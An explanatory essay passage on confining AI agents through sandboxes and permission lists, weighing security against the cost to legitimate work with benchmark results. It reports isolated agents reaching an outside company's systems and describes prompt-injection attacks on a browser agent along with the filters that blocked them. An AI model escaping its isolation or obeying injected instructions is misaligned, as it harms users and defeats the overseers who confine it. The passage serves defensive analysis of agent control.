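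Enforced isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated reached an outside company's systems, according to an investigation for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In September, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents.

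Saltzer and Schroeder would not have found such failures surprising. By 1975, testers had tried to break into many general-purpose computer systems, and they got at protected information every time. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that proving a system prevents all unauthorised use would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. This is the same difficulty as listing every route to a catastrophe, though it is more manageable for one sandbox with a few connections than for the whole world.

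### The cost to ordinary work

The test scores also give a rough idea of how much restrictions harm legitimate users. Without code and image tools, Opus 5 lost more than half its score on BenchCAD, which an engineering firm would hardly accept. It lost only two points on GDP.pdf, so an office that mainly reads documents might not notice the difference.

Isolation limits an agent less when people can put everything it needs inside the sandbox. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a working program and its documentation but not the source code, and must rebuild the program without the internet. On the 166 tasks that Anthropic counted, Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden checks after one long session and 93% after five. Internet access might have raised these scores, but the agent could evidently do most of the work without it.

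Office work is harder to isolate. AutomationBench simulates companies that use dozens of connected applications, including email, customer records and shared documents. The agent has to find the right functions itself and often call many in sequence, and a permission list would have to include them all in advance. If a task needs 20 permissions and each independently has a 95% chance of being on the list, only about 36% of tasks can run without interruption. Asking a person to approve each missing permission brings back the delays discussed under autonomy.

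People tend to remove restrictions they find tiresome, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their principles. OpenClaw makes removing restrictions very easy, since owners can let it run with all their own permissions. Huawei's cloud business warns that anyone who compromises an agent set up this way gains control of the whole machine, and advises against granting permissions with one click to save time.

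Restrictions also protect users from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Even if the agent is well-behaved and the user honest, the attacker can misuse whatever access the agent has. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios with ten attacks in each. With extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, 3.7% of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded when one program checked incoming material for hidden instructions and another blocked dangerous-looking actions. Checks like these block only certain uses of a tool, which should interfere less with ordinary work than removing the tool. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the checks blocked in these tests, so it is unclear how much they would hinder users.

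Some of the tools that code can't replace are also among those an agent needs least. Most programming jobs don't require a bank account, a laboratory robot or the password to a company's main database, so an organisation can refuse an agent all of these without making it worse at writing software. Taking away code execution would block many more substitutes for withheld tools, but it would also stop the agent from testing the programs it writes.
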